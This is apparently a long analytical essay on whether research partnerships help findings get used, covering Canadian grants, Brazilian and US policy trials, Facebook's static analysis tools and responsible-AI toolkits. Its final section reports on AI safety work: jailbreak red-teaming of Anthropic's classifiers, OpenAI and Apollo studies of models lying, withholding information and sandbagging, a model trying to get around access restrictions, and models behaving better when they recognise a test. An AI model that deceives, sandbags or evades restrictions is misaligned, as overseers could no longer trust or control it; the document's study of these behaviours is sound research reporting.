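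The answers are also hard to reconcile. About 74% of researchers with partnership grants said their work had already helped to improve Canadians' health, but only 48% said anyone had turned it into a real-world application. It is hard to see how a study could improve people's health without being applied in some way. McLean and Tucker say the discrepancy has no obvious explanation, but suggest that researchers who reported health benefits may have assumed that application had already occurred. Researchers may also have been giving a general impression of their project's value.

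Researchers who received push grants were also pleased with them. These were small CIHR grants for spreading findings after a study had ended, through events, websites or summaries. Between 74% and 81% of recipients, depending on the type of grant, said the money had led to outcomes that would not have occurred otherwise. Such answers cannot establish that partnership works better than push, because people who receive a grant tend to say it was useful.

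The comparison fails the fair test in other ways. Researchers chose which grants to apply for, so those with partnership grants probably had more practical questions and better contacts to begin with. CIHR did not directly measure what knowledge users did. It also ran the evaluation itself, and the working group included Graham, the executive who had named IKT. The group chose its case studies for their exceptional outcomes, so the cases can show how a partnership might succeed but not how often one does.

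### Evidence from health outcomes

Halvorsrud, Kucharska and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying evidence of effectiveness in the co-creation of research*, used a more rigorous method on a different question. They started with 50 earlier reviews of co-production, which rarely tested whether it achieved its intended results. They then searched the studies cited in 13 of those reviews for quantitative research in which patients or members of the public helped design or carry out a project. They found 26 such studies and combined the results in a meta-analysis.

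The studies used different scales, so Halvorsrud and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Their estimate for physical health was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.25 puts the average person in the better group ahead of about 60% of the other group. They also found gains in healthy behaviour (0.14), access to health services (0.36) and what they call community functions (0.56, the largest effect). The estimate for people's confidence in their own abilities was 0.34, but it came from only three studies, and the true effect could be close to zero.

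These effects are respectable for public health and suggest that projects designed with the public can benefit people. They do not show that co-production makes anyone more likely to use research. None of the outcomes was a decision by a health authority or a change in a hospital's routine, and the partners were patients and members of the public rather than managers who could order such a change. The projects also seldom involved their partners in evaluation or dissemination, the stages closest to use.

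As with the trials of jointly designed school programmes, a good result for a programme does not show that partnership improved it. Mental health outcomes were significantly better when partners had helped with more than one stage of the research, which bears more directly on the effect of partnership. But projects that involve the public more deeply may also have more money or more committed staff, and it is hard to separate these explanations by comparing projects.

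### A briefing that changed policy in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of giving Brazilian mayors a short talk about other people's studies. The talk should achieve little if people mainly use research they have helped to shape. The mayors have considerable power over local policy, and the researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains mayors and represents their interests.

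In October and November 2016, the confederation held a convention for mayors about to begin a four-year term. From a sample of 1,818 attending mayors, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to an optional 45-minute session. A presenter explained what an impact evaluation is and described randomised trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. In one Peruvian study, simple letters raised compliance by 10%, and letters adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The mayors left with a printed summary.

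Among the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff, usually in the finance department, whether the municipality sent reminders to taxpayers. In the control group, 32% of municipalities did. Attending raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, inviting a mayor raised that probability by about four points on average.

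This design is much stronger than that of any of the partnership evaluations. Because mayors were invited at random, keen ones were equally likely to be in either group. Most of the people who reported on the policy had not attended the session, although they might have known about it. The researchers reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities, and the response rate did not differ between the groups. They also checked whether the session had simply made mayors more interested in collecting taxes, and found no increase in another common policy, financial incentives for paying taxes.

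Hjort and colleagues cannot be sure that the research persuaded the mayors. Some may have learned for the first time that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. The researchers also picked an easy case, since the letters are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. They counted "use" broadly too, as the control group's reminders included text messages, flyers and media advertising.

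A separate experiment, with 764 officials from 579 municipalities, tested whether they wanted research. The officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter did not change them. Those who came to think more highly of the programme would also pay more for advice on how to run it.

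The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not by nearly as much as a simple statistical model would. A Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so under the model it should have counted for about 11 times as much against an official's prior belief. The officials gave it less than twice the weight. A research partner might have helped them weigh the evidence better. Still, the officials wanted the findings and believed them without having helped produce them.

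The Brazilian result therefore contradicts a strong case for partnership, which holds that push hardly ever works, but it is less of a problem for a moderate one. Before choosing reminder letters, the researchers had used focus groups and surveys to learn what mayors cared about, and many had said they wanted more tax revenue. An organisation the mayors already belonged to hosted the session. The mayors did not help choose the research question, but the researchers had learned enough about them to offer an answer they could use.

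### Joint trials that cities did not act on

The opposite happened in American cities, where the partnership worked well but the findings mostly went unused. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began in Britain, helps governments test "nudges", small changes to how a message or choice is presented that may alter what people do. Its North American office opened in 2015 and ran randomised trials with city departments. One trial compared the usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one, measuring how many recipients of each paid within three months.

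In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 of these trials in 30 cities. The arrangement had most of what advocates of IKT ask for. City departments took part because they wanted help with a policy problem. Their staff designed the messages with the behavioural scientists, and lawyers and communications staff joined in, so most legal and political objections came up before the trial began. The team tried to test only messages that the city could realistically keep using. The staff who worked on a trial would generally also put its result into practice. Afterwards the scientists wrote a short, non-technical report and presented it to city leaders.

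On average, the nudges in the trials raised the outcome the city cared about by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. In 45% of the trials, at least one version of the message had a statistically significant positive effect.

Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department what it had done since its trial. They asked for a copy of the current letter or email and compared it with the versions in the trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it at any time after the trial ended. This is a better measure of use than a manager's opinion. They got an answer for all 73 trials, including those that had failed.

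Cities had adopted a nudge after 20 of the trials, or 27%. The result of the trial made little difference: the adoption rate was 30% when the effect was positive and statistically significant, and 25% when it was zero or negative. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% for the weakest third of trials to 38% for the strongest third, but with so few trials this could be due to chance. Cities seem to have used the evidence mainly to choose between versions. They adopted a nudge after six trials that had tested several versions, and in five of those cases they chose the version that had worked best.

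Forgetting the results does not explain this, since 14 of the 15 city staff who mentioned them years later remembered them correctly. The adoption rate was 33% when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19% when no one was. Larger cities also adopted somewhat more often than smaller ones, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

By far the best predictor of whether a city kept a nudge was whether it had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities kept the nudge after 14 of the 21 trials in which the partners changed an existing letter or email (67%), but after only six of the 52 in which the message was new (12%). Researchers, government workers and nudge-unit staff who predicted the results expected a gap of 11 percentage points on average, but it was 55. The gap remained about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared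 trials within the same city and controlled for the policy area, the type of nudge and the seniority of the staff.

Their explanation is organisational inertia. If a city already sends a monthly bill, it has staff and money for the job, and changing the wording takes little effort. A new reminder needs a person, a schedule and a place in the budget, which the trial provided only temporarily. Whenever cities failed to adopt a new message, they had stopped sending any message at all. The cost of printing and postage cannot be the main reason, because the pattern was the same for emails and other online messages. Cities also dropped two new messages that had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

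Cities did not choose at random which trials would use an existing message, so some unmeasured difference could account for part of the gap. For example, a department might send a new letter only for a problem it considers less important. City employees' views on what would help them adopt successful nudges fit either explanation. They ranked greater priority from decision-makers above money, staff or training, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders least helpful.

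The study has no comparison group of cities that received the same findings without a partner, so it cannot show whether partnership raised the adoption rate. Cities might have adopted even fewer nudges if they had only been sent a report. The 27% also leaves out some of what the cities gained. One department dropped the text reminders it had tested for court hearings but began sending similar ones about citations, and some cities went on to run their own trials. But the study shows that a city can help choose the problem and design the solution, learn that it works, and still not use it. Kothari and colleagues' theory allows for this, but the conditions it gives for success concern how the partners share power. In these cities, adoption seems to have depended instead on whether anyone had the job of sending the letter.

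### Comparing Brazil with the American cities

The 10-point effect in Brazil is an increase over what municipalities would have done anyway, whereas the 27% adoption rate in the United States includes any adoption that would have happened anyway. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that partnership works better.

The two results can be compared more closely, though only roughly. Without the session, about 68% of the Brazilian municipalities would not have been sending reminders. The session raised the share sending them by 10 points, so it persuaded around 15% of the attending mayors who would otherwise not have sent them. Most of those municipalities were presumably starting something new, and American cities kept 12% of their new messages. On these figures, a 45-minute talk did about as well as a joint trial at getting a local government to take up a new kind of message. The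 countries, messages and measures differ too much for the gap between 15% and 12% to be meaningful, but the joint trials show no obvious advantage.

DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs of the same inertia. Municipalities that were already sending some communication seemed more likely to be persuaded by the information than those that were not, although the researchers say another model could explain the pattern. They also cite a study of 41 trials funded by the US aid agency, in which innovations were more likely to spread if they used established distribution channels.

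This suggests that partners could help by steering a study towards a change that fits an existing routine. A partner inside the department would know which letters it already sends, who is responsible for them and when the wording is next due for revision, while outside researchers may not. DellaVigna and colleagues recommend anticipating bottlenecks to adoption when designing a trial. The American partners had tried to do this by testing only messages that cities could plausibly adopt, yet 52 of their 73 trials tested a new message rather than a change to an existing one. Working together did not by itself lead them to the studies that cities were most likely to use.

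### What partnership costs

Partnership has to raise the use of research enough to justify the extra work. Researchers and knowledge users told McLean and Tucker that building the relationship was the hardest part of a project and took the most time and money. They also said universities gave researchers little credit for it when judging their careers. In the studies that Gagliardi and colleagues reviewed, the most common obstacles were partners' different needs and priorities and their lack of skill in working this way.

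The Canadian evaluation nevertheless presents partnership grants as good value. For every C$100,000 that CIHR invested, they produced about 16 items such as websites, decision aids and presentations, compared with six for ordinary grants. This calculation counts only CIHR's money. For the largest type of partnership grant, partners contributed an average of about C$151,000 in cash and services, compared with C$118,000 from CIHR. Including the partners' share reduces the output of those grants from about 18 items per C$100,000 to about eight. Ordinary grants outside biomedicine produced about nine, though some of them may also have had outside support that the figures leave out. Producing these items also doesn't show that anyone used the research.

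In the American cities, the Behavioural Insights Team gave its advice for free, while the departments paid for staff time and materials. Besides the completed trials, the team's records list 27 that it began with a city but abandoned because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. Assuming none of those led to a change, cities adopted a nudge from 20 of the roughly 100 projects the partners started. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that adopting every effective nudge would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with an actual improvement of about 0.9.

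By contrast, about 330 mayors attended the Brazilian sessions, and the estimated effect implies that around 33 municipalities took up reminders as a result, so the cost per municipality must have been low. But the presenter could offer the mayors a proven policy only because other researchers had already paid for the trials, some of them in partnership with tax authorities or other public bodies. Push can spread an existing answer cheaply, but it doesn't help an organisation whose problem nobody has studied, or whose circumstances are so unusual that it needs its own evidence.

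Researchers will probably need partners to produce that evidence. They will also need someone with the authority to assign staff and money for continued use of the result, and would do well to arrange this before the study begins.

These studies show that partnership is neither always necessary nor sufficient for research to be used. Some Brazilian mayors adopted a policy after hearing about research they had no part in, and American cities dropped most of the successful nudges they had helped to design. None of the studies tested whether partnership raises the odds of use for findings that are costly or complicated to apply, where advocates expect it to help most.

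## Designing software and responsible-AI tools with the engineers who use them

Evidence about software engineers is a better guide to AI labs than evidence about mayors, because taking up a new testing method involves more work than acting on a finding by telling someone to send a letter, as a mayor can. An engineer has to fit the method to the company's code, run it and deal with whatever it turns up, often while working to a deadline. Evidence about engineers can also be more precise, because a company's own systems can record whether they acted on a tool's results.

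### User participation in software projects

Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined the findings of 82 studies and concluded that having future users help design software was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. They suspected that much of the effect on attitudes came from the emphasis academics and consultants had placed on participation.

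Their advice depends on the purpose of the project. If the aim is to get people to accept a system, participation should make future users care about it. If the aim is productivity, participation should give developers the knowledge of users' work that they lack, which is often what von Hippel called sticky information. An AI safety method needs both, because engineers have to be willing to run it and it has to catch the problem.

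Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013), in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They collected 133 correlations between user involvement and system success from 86 studies, and 123 (92%) were positive. But they counted only statistically significant correlations, which left out studies that found no clear relationship. The most common measure of success was user satisfaction, which appeared in 50 studies. Only 18 studies measured use of the system, and "use" could mean only an intention to use it. Correlations between participation and finishing on time and within budget ranged from −0.47 to 0.51.

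Both reviews support the claim that people think better of software they have helped to design. They provide less evidence that the software itself is better. Correlations could also arise because well-run companies both consult their users and build good systems.

### Infer at Facebook

Infer is a static analysis tool, which means it checks other programs' source code for bugs without running them. For example, it can find places where an app would crash because a value it needs is missing. Cristiano Calcagno of Imperial College London, Dino Distefano of Queen Mary, University of London, and their collaborators developed the underlying theory between 2005 and 2011. Calcagno and Distefano founded the company Monoidics in 2009 to sell the tool. In 2013 Facebook bought the company's assets and hired its engineers, according to *Infer*, a case study that Imperial College London submitted to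 Britain's national assessment of research.

At first, the team ran Infer every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app. They reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. They believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, but developers fixed almost none of the issues, as Distefano and colleagues (2019) recall in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*.

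The team then began showing developers the reports during code review, when colleagues check a programmer's proposed change. Infer analysed each change as it was submitted and posted warnings as comments in the review, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. The fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolved, rose from near zero to more than 70%. Facebook reported a rate of around 80% when it released Infer as open-source software in 2015.

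The analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. A report from the nightly list interrupted other work and made them recall code they had put aside, whereas during a review they were already thinking about the code. A comment on a new change also usually reached the person who had caused the problem, while an issue from the list could go to someone who had never worked on that part of the app.

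The nightly trial was small, but chance cannot explain the result, because at a 70% fix rate developers would have fixed 14 to 21 of the issues. The comparison was not controlled, though. The nightly list covered bugs already in the app, while the comments normally covered only bugs that a new change would introduce, and developers may feel less urgency about an old bug that nobody has complained about. Colleagues reviewing the change could also see the comments, which may have made them harder to ignore.

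Infer is good evidence that a tool needs to fit its users' workflow, but weak evidence for co-design, because Facebook's developers did not help to design the analysis. Imperial College London describes Infer's core as a faithful version of the academic research, although a university making a case for its own impact has reason to stress this. The research also made Infer fast enough for code review. A full run could take more than an hour, but the theory lets Infer analyse each procedure separately, so it can check a change without going back over millions of lines of code.

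The Infer team lacked a fairly small piece of knowledge about how developers work. The developers were not surprised that the first attempt failed, so asking them beforehand might have prevented the failure. But the team could also learn by trial and error, because it worked inside the company, controlled how the tool delivered its reports and could see the fix rate. An outside researcher with the same tool might have learned only that nobody was using it. This is an argument for having access to the organisation, and joint design is one way to get it. Amazon, Mozilla and Spotify later used Infer without having helped create it, and Spotify's engineers extended it to suit their own process.

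The fix rates also resemble what DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities, which mostly kept improvements to letters they were already sending and dropped new letters.

### Two tools that engineers helped to shape

Users had more influence on two other tools at Facebook. One was RacerD, an addition to Infer that looks for data races. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. RacerD's makers had spent ten months on a tool meant to prove that code had no data races, and expected to launch it in another year. Then engineers on the Android app's News Feed heard about the project. They were about to convert the app so that several parts could run at once, which risked introducing data races into hundreds of pieces of code.

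The engineers needed help sooner, and a tool that could follow a chain of calls from one part of the program to another. The makers gave up on proving that code was free of races and built a simpler tool to quickly report bugs worth fixing. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. One Android engineer said that without Infer the conversion "would not have been tenable".

The other tool, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy flaws in the code behind Facebook's website. Its makers began with a list of serious past flaws from the company's security engineers and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. When a security engineer finds a new kind of flaw, the makers draft a rule to detect it and refine the rule with that engineer. Facebook found 43% of its severe security bugs through Zoncolan, and staff acted on about 80% of the tool's reports.

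Security engineers also work through a list of Zoncolan's warnings for the entire codebase. App developers had ignored a similar list, but it fits security engineers' workflow because their job includes looking for flaws in existing code.

These tools do not show that co-design raises the fix rate. RacerD's fix rate was about 50%, lower than the original Infer analysis's, but the two figures are not comparable because data races are hard to debug. An "action" on a Zoncolan report could be a security engineer asking another team to make the repair. All the figures come from employees describing their own tools. But the engineers' involvement clearly changed what the makers built, especially with RacerD. Without the request from News Feed, the makers would have kept working on a more ambitious tool that might have arrived too late for the conversion.

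### What studies of responsible AI report

Engineers already want to fix crashes, but they may not see biased decisions, invasions of privacy or unexplained results as their problem. The industry calls work on such harms responsible AI. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). All six thought taking ethics into account was useful, but none said their development practices did so.

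*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 100 of the studies found that tools, checklists and policies were too general. Practitioners had trouble turning their companies' principles into steps they could follow. Many toolkits check only a model's output, which doesn't help someone still choosing the data or defining the problem. Needs also differ between products. For example, a bank has to comply with fair-lending law, while a chatbot team has to judge the tone of whole conversations.

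Nineteen of the papers proposed tools for a particular use, industry or stage of development, and many of these tools were designed with practitioners. Deng and colleagues think such tools match real work more closely, and they call for more of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly practitioners' opinions. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two ran controlled experiments.

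A complaint that tools are too general also doesn't show that people would use more specific ones. More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI too little support compared with building and releasing products, so teams may not have time to use even a tailored checklist.

### Farsight

One of the better-tested examples is Farsight, which helps people anticipate harms from applications they are building on a language model. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) worked at Google and recruited ten employees there to help with the design. Each brought a prompt they had recently written (instructions for a model) to a one-hour session. None of the six who lacked expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms when writing prompts. One software engineer said, "I don't use policy tools unless I have to", referring to things like compliance checklists.

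The researchers therefore put Farsight inside the software where people write prompts. A symbol changes to a warning if the prompt resembles news reports in a database of AI failures. Clicking it opens a sidebar that lists relevant incidents, along with possible uses and harms that a language model suggests. From there, users can open a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and the harms they might suffer. Users can edit every part of the diagram.

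The ten employees tried early prototypes, rated 15 design ideas and suggested others. The researchers adopted their suggestion to let users sort harms into categories and rate their severity. But the researchers had already chosen the problem and begun designing the tool. Under the definition of IKT that Kothari and colleagues use, this was consultation on a design rather than IKT. Nothing suggests that the employees had the authority to make Google's teams use the tool.

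To evaluate Farsight, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people at Google and randomly assigned 14 to begin with each of three tools, allowing for their availability. The tools were Farsight, Farsight Lite (a version without the editable diagram), and a document that combined two existing guides. Before and after using the tool, participants spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that a simple AI application might cause. On average, they listed 2.42 more harms after using Farsight, 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after using the existing guides.

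The Farsight study has an advantage over many others in the field because it measured what people could do afterwards as well as whether they liked the tool. But it was small and came from one company. The main statistical test compared each group's change with zero, not with the changes in the other groups. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the harms that participants listed after using Farsight to be no more likely or severe than those they had listed before. The raters did not know which tool each person had used, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, so their scores could easily have missed a difference.

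The experiment also could not show whether co-design had helped. Farsight differs from the existing guides in many ways, including its real news stories and its suggestions from a language model, and a team might have thought of both without involving users. In the design sessions, the ability to add and edit uses was one of the two highest-rated ideas, at 4.2 out of 5, and the diagram scored 4.1. Farsight Lite left both out and kept the warning symbol, the sidebar and the related incidents, which had scored between 3.3 and 3.5. Its users improved at least as much as users of the full version. The groups were too small for the difference between the versions to mean much, but there is no sign that the features rated highly in the design sessions made users better at anticipating harms.

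### The fairness checklist

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked through successive drafts of a checklist with 48 practitioners, because they thought practitioners might misuse a checklist that did not reflect their needs. In the published *AI Fairness Checklist*, they remind teams that checking each race, gender or age group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several of these groups.

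The checklist was still meant for many kinds of AI product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, that general-purpose resources can lack the detail people need to use them. They studied how practitioners might adapt this checklist. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into their existing tools. They contrast this with earlier research, in which teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work.

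The follow-up suggests that practitioners can make a checklist usable, but it does not measure how many teams use one routinely. It also shows a limit of co-design. Forty-eight people could help make the checklist clear and realistic, but they could not know the local circumstances of every team that would later receive it, so those teams had to do some of the design work themselves.

### General toolkits that companies later adopted

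The same review provides the strongest evidence against the need for tailored tools. Fairlearn, from Microsoft, and AIF360, from IBM, are free software packages that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and offer ways to reduce those differences. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about such toolkits, but in studies published since 2023, practitioners use them to audit products and adapt them to their own work. Deng and colleagues report similar changes with general tools for explaining a model's decisions.

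If this account is right, general tools can become part of routine practice without their makers partnering with each company that adopts them. Deng and colleagues also report that, over the same period, more of the companies created jobs in responsible AI, adopted internal policies and prepared for regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. The review cannot separate the effects of these changes, but a free toolkit would plausibly gain users once companies employed people to test for bias, who could also tailor it. The toolkits may have been good enough for these specialists but too general for busy engineers with no training in fairness.

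The trend is uncertain because most of the studies used interviews with different people at different times, and some of the later interviews were with specialists, who would be more likely to know the toolkits. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes, not about how often anyone ran Fairlearn.

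The reviewers also have ties to the companies and tools they discuss. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet the review's criteria. Two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, co-wrote both checklist papers. The reviewers do report understaffed teams and superficial checks in the industry. But the conclusion that companies have improved, partly by using tools from companies such as Microsoft, would be more convincing if it came from people without these ties.

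People can also adopt a toolkit and misuse it, and a survey of toolkit use would still count them as adopters. In 2023, Balayn (one of the reviewers) and others found that many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked measures to justify the claim that their model was fair.

### Usability and effectiveness

Tests of responsible-AI tools rarely look for such problems. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools. They define usability as how easily particular people can use a tool, and effectiveness as the degree to which using it causes the intended result in a given setting. Most evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and two of those relied on a classroom exercise and a series of pilot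 workshops.

Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. But the typical test they describe would reveal little about transfer to the workplace. One person works alone with the tool, often on a public dataset such as 1994 US census records. That person might find the tool just as easy to use at work but still be unable to persuade a manager to delay a product over what it showed.

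Farsight's evaluation went further, but it did not measure effectiveness in this sense either. Wang and colleagues give an invented example of a teacher who uses Farsight while building an app to give feedback on essays, decides that the harms outweigh the convenience and abandons the project. They did not follow up with participants at work to see whether any had changed or abandoned a real project.

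Berman and colleagues also question the assumption that a tool should fit into existing work. Toolmakers often promise that users will need to write little code or can skip the instructions. But many responsible-AI tools are meant to make people stop and reconsider how they work, and a tool that causes no disruption may fail at this. Infer could fit into existing work without this conflict because programmers review code to find faults, and its warnings helped them do that. The schedule may have no similar step for a tool that raises doubts about whether to release a product at all, however closely its makers work with engineers. Unless managers also agree to act on its results, co-design could produce a tool that engineers like mainly because it requires little of them.

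The effectiveness of these tools is hard to test because toolmakers have little money for evaluation, the software keeps changing, and researchers struggle to get access to practitioners' workplaces. A company could test a tool more easily by giving it to half of its product teams, chosen at random, and counting how often each half changed a design or delayed a release. The result would be a measure similar to Infer's fix rate, although someone would still have to judge whether the changes reduced harm.

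Berman and his co-authors had all worked in industry research, and Michael Madaio also worked on Farsight and led both checklist studies. The research on co-designed tools therefore comes partly from a small group, who have been fairly open about the weaknesses of this work. There is also little evidence so far about methods for frontier models. Most of the studies in the 2026 review concern older systems that classify or predict, and Deng and colleagues include labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic among the workplaces that researchers still need to study.

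## AI safety methods built inside labs, jointly and outside

A researcher can write a fairness checklist without seeing any company's product, but safety methods for frontier models often require more access. Changing how a model behaves requires training it further, and monitoring its internal workings while it answers requires the model itself, which leading labs rarely share. Outsiders therefore tend to produce different kinds of methods from labs, and any comparison of how well their methods transfer has to account for that difference.

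Nearly all the evidence comes from labs and the organisations that work with them. They usually write about methods that reached a product and have little reason to describe the ones that did not.

### Constitutional classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its constitutional classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Each classifier is a model that scores text for harm. Engineers write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model turns the list into example conversations, and the classifiers learn from them. To cover a new danger, the engineers edit the list and generate more examples.

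The research question behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) came from inside Anthropic. The paper describes the project as part of the company's commitments under its own policy on increasingly capable models. The researchers treated practical deployment as a design goal alongside resistance to attack. The classifiers had to use little computing power, refuse few legitimate requests and still let users see replies appear word by word.

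Anthropic designed the prototype primarily to resist attacks. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. The team then trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation to answer.

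Sharma and colleagues thought the system could be deployed despite those drawbacks. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. All of them worked at Anthropic, and several had worked on the first version.

They redesigned it in stages. Further testing had exposed weaknesses in the older design, which checked prompts and replies separately, so the team replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that judges each reply together with its prompt. This was harder to defeat but needed 50% more computing. They then put a lighter classifier in front, which read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one. The lighter classifier could be over-cautious, because passing a conversation on did not mean refusing it. The computing needed fell by a factor of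 5.4, although a more efficient version of the stronger classifier alone accounted for a factor of three.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the model already computes as it writes. The team estimates that, for one publicly available model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation than even a small separate classifier. The table gives the figures for each stage.

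| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that extra computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals of harmless queries from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first claim fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But most of the fall in refusals came before the redesign, since the older design, as the team ran it for this comparison, already refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the one before it, a small drawback given that it cuts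 computing by a factor of eight.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any that deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongly refused requests could be lower. The figure comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" that began in December 2025, in which the team ran the new system on live traffic to see what it would flag.

The evidence on robustness comes from very few events. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, the redesign clearly made the method much cheaper to run, with no sign that it became easier to defeat.

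An outside team would have struggled to make these trade-offs. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A researcher with only the public data would not have known that one system refused users almost twice as often as the other.

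### Training models not to act covertly

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published the best-known joint study of a training method in September 2025. The study dealt with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 were not yet capable of full scheming, so they measured "covert actions" such as lying, withholding information and deliberately doing badly on a test. They tried to reduce these through "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written rules and follow them. The rules in this study forbade covert action and required the model to be open about what it was doing.

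The Decoder also reports that OpenAI was already using deliberative alignment. Only the application to scheming was new, so the study is a poor test of whether partnership helps a training method transfer.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept that application. Labs publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. The alignment training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI used a large and varied set of examples to teach the model to apply the company's general rules of conduct. It does not mention the anti-scheming rules or the study with Apollo. OpenAI may still use those rules, since a short summary of training leaves out a great deal.

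Better behaviour in a later model would not settle the question either. After it finished training Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether the model would respect a warning or an access restriction in a workplace task. Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's work, and nobody outside the company can tell how much any one method contributed.

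A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that this limits what its alignment results can show. The problem affects the decision to adopt a training method as well as its later evaluation, since engineers might keep a method that had mainly taught the model to behave well when tested.

The evidence that Apollo's tests remained in use is clearer. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on Apollo's external evaluations for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, which the joint study had counted as a covert action.

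### Government testing of safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models under voluntary agreements with labs. In 2025 both worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find flaws in the companies' safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK testers began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They received unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of the models with some protections removed, OpenAI's internal policies, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. The two teams met about once a week. The testers would report a problem, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and the testers would try again.

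The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the problem, OpenAI repaired the product, changed how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the product worked. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released version, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

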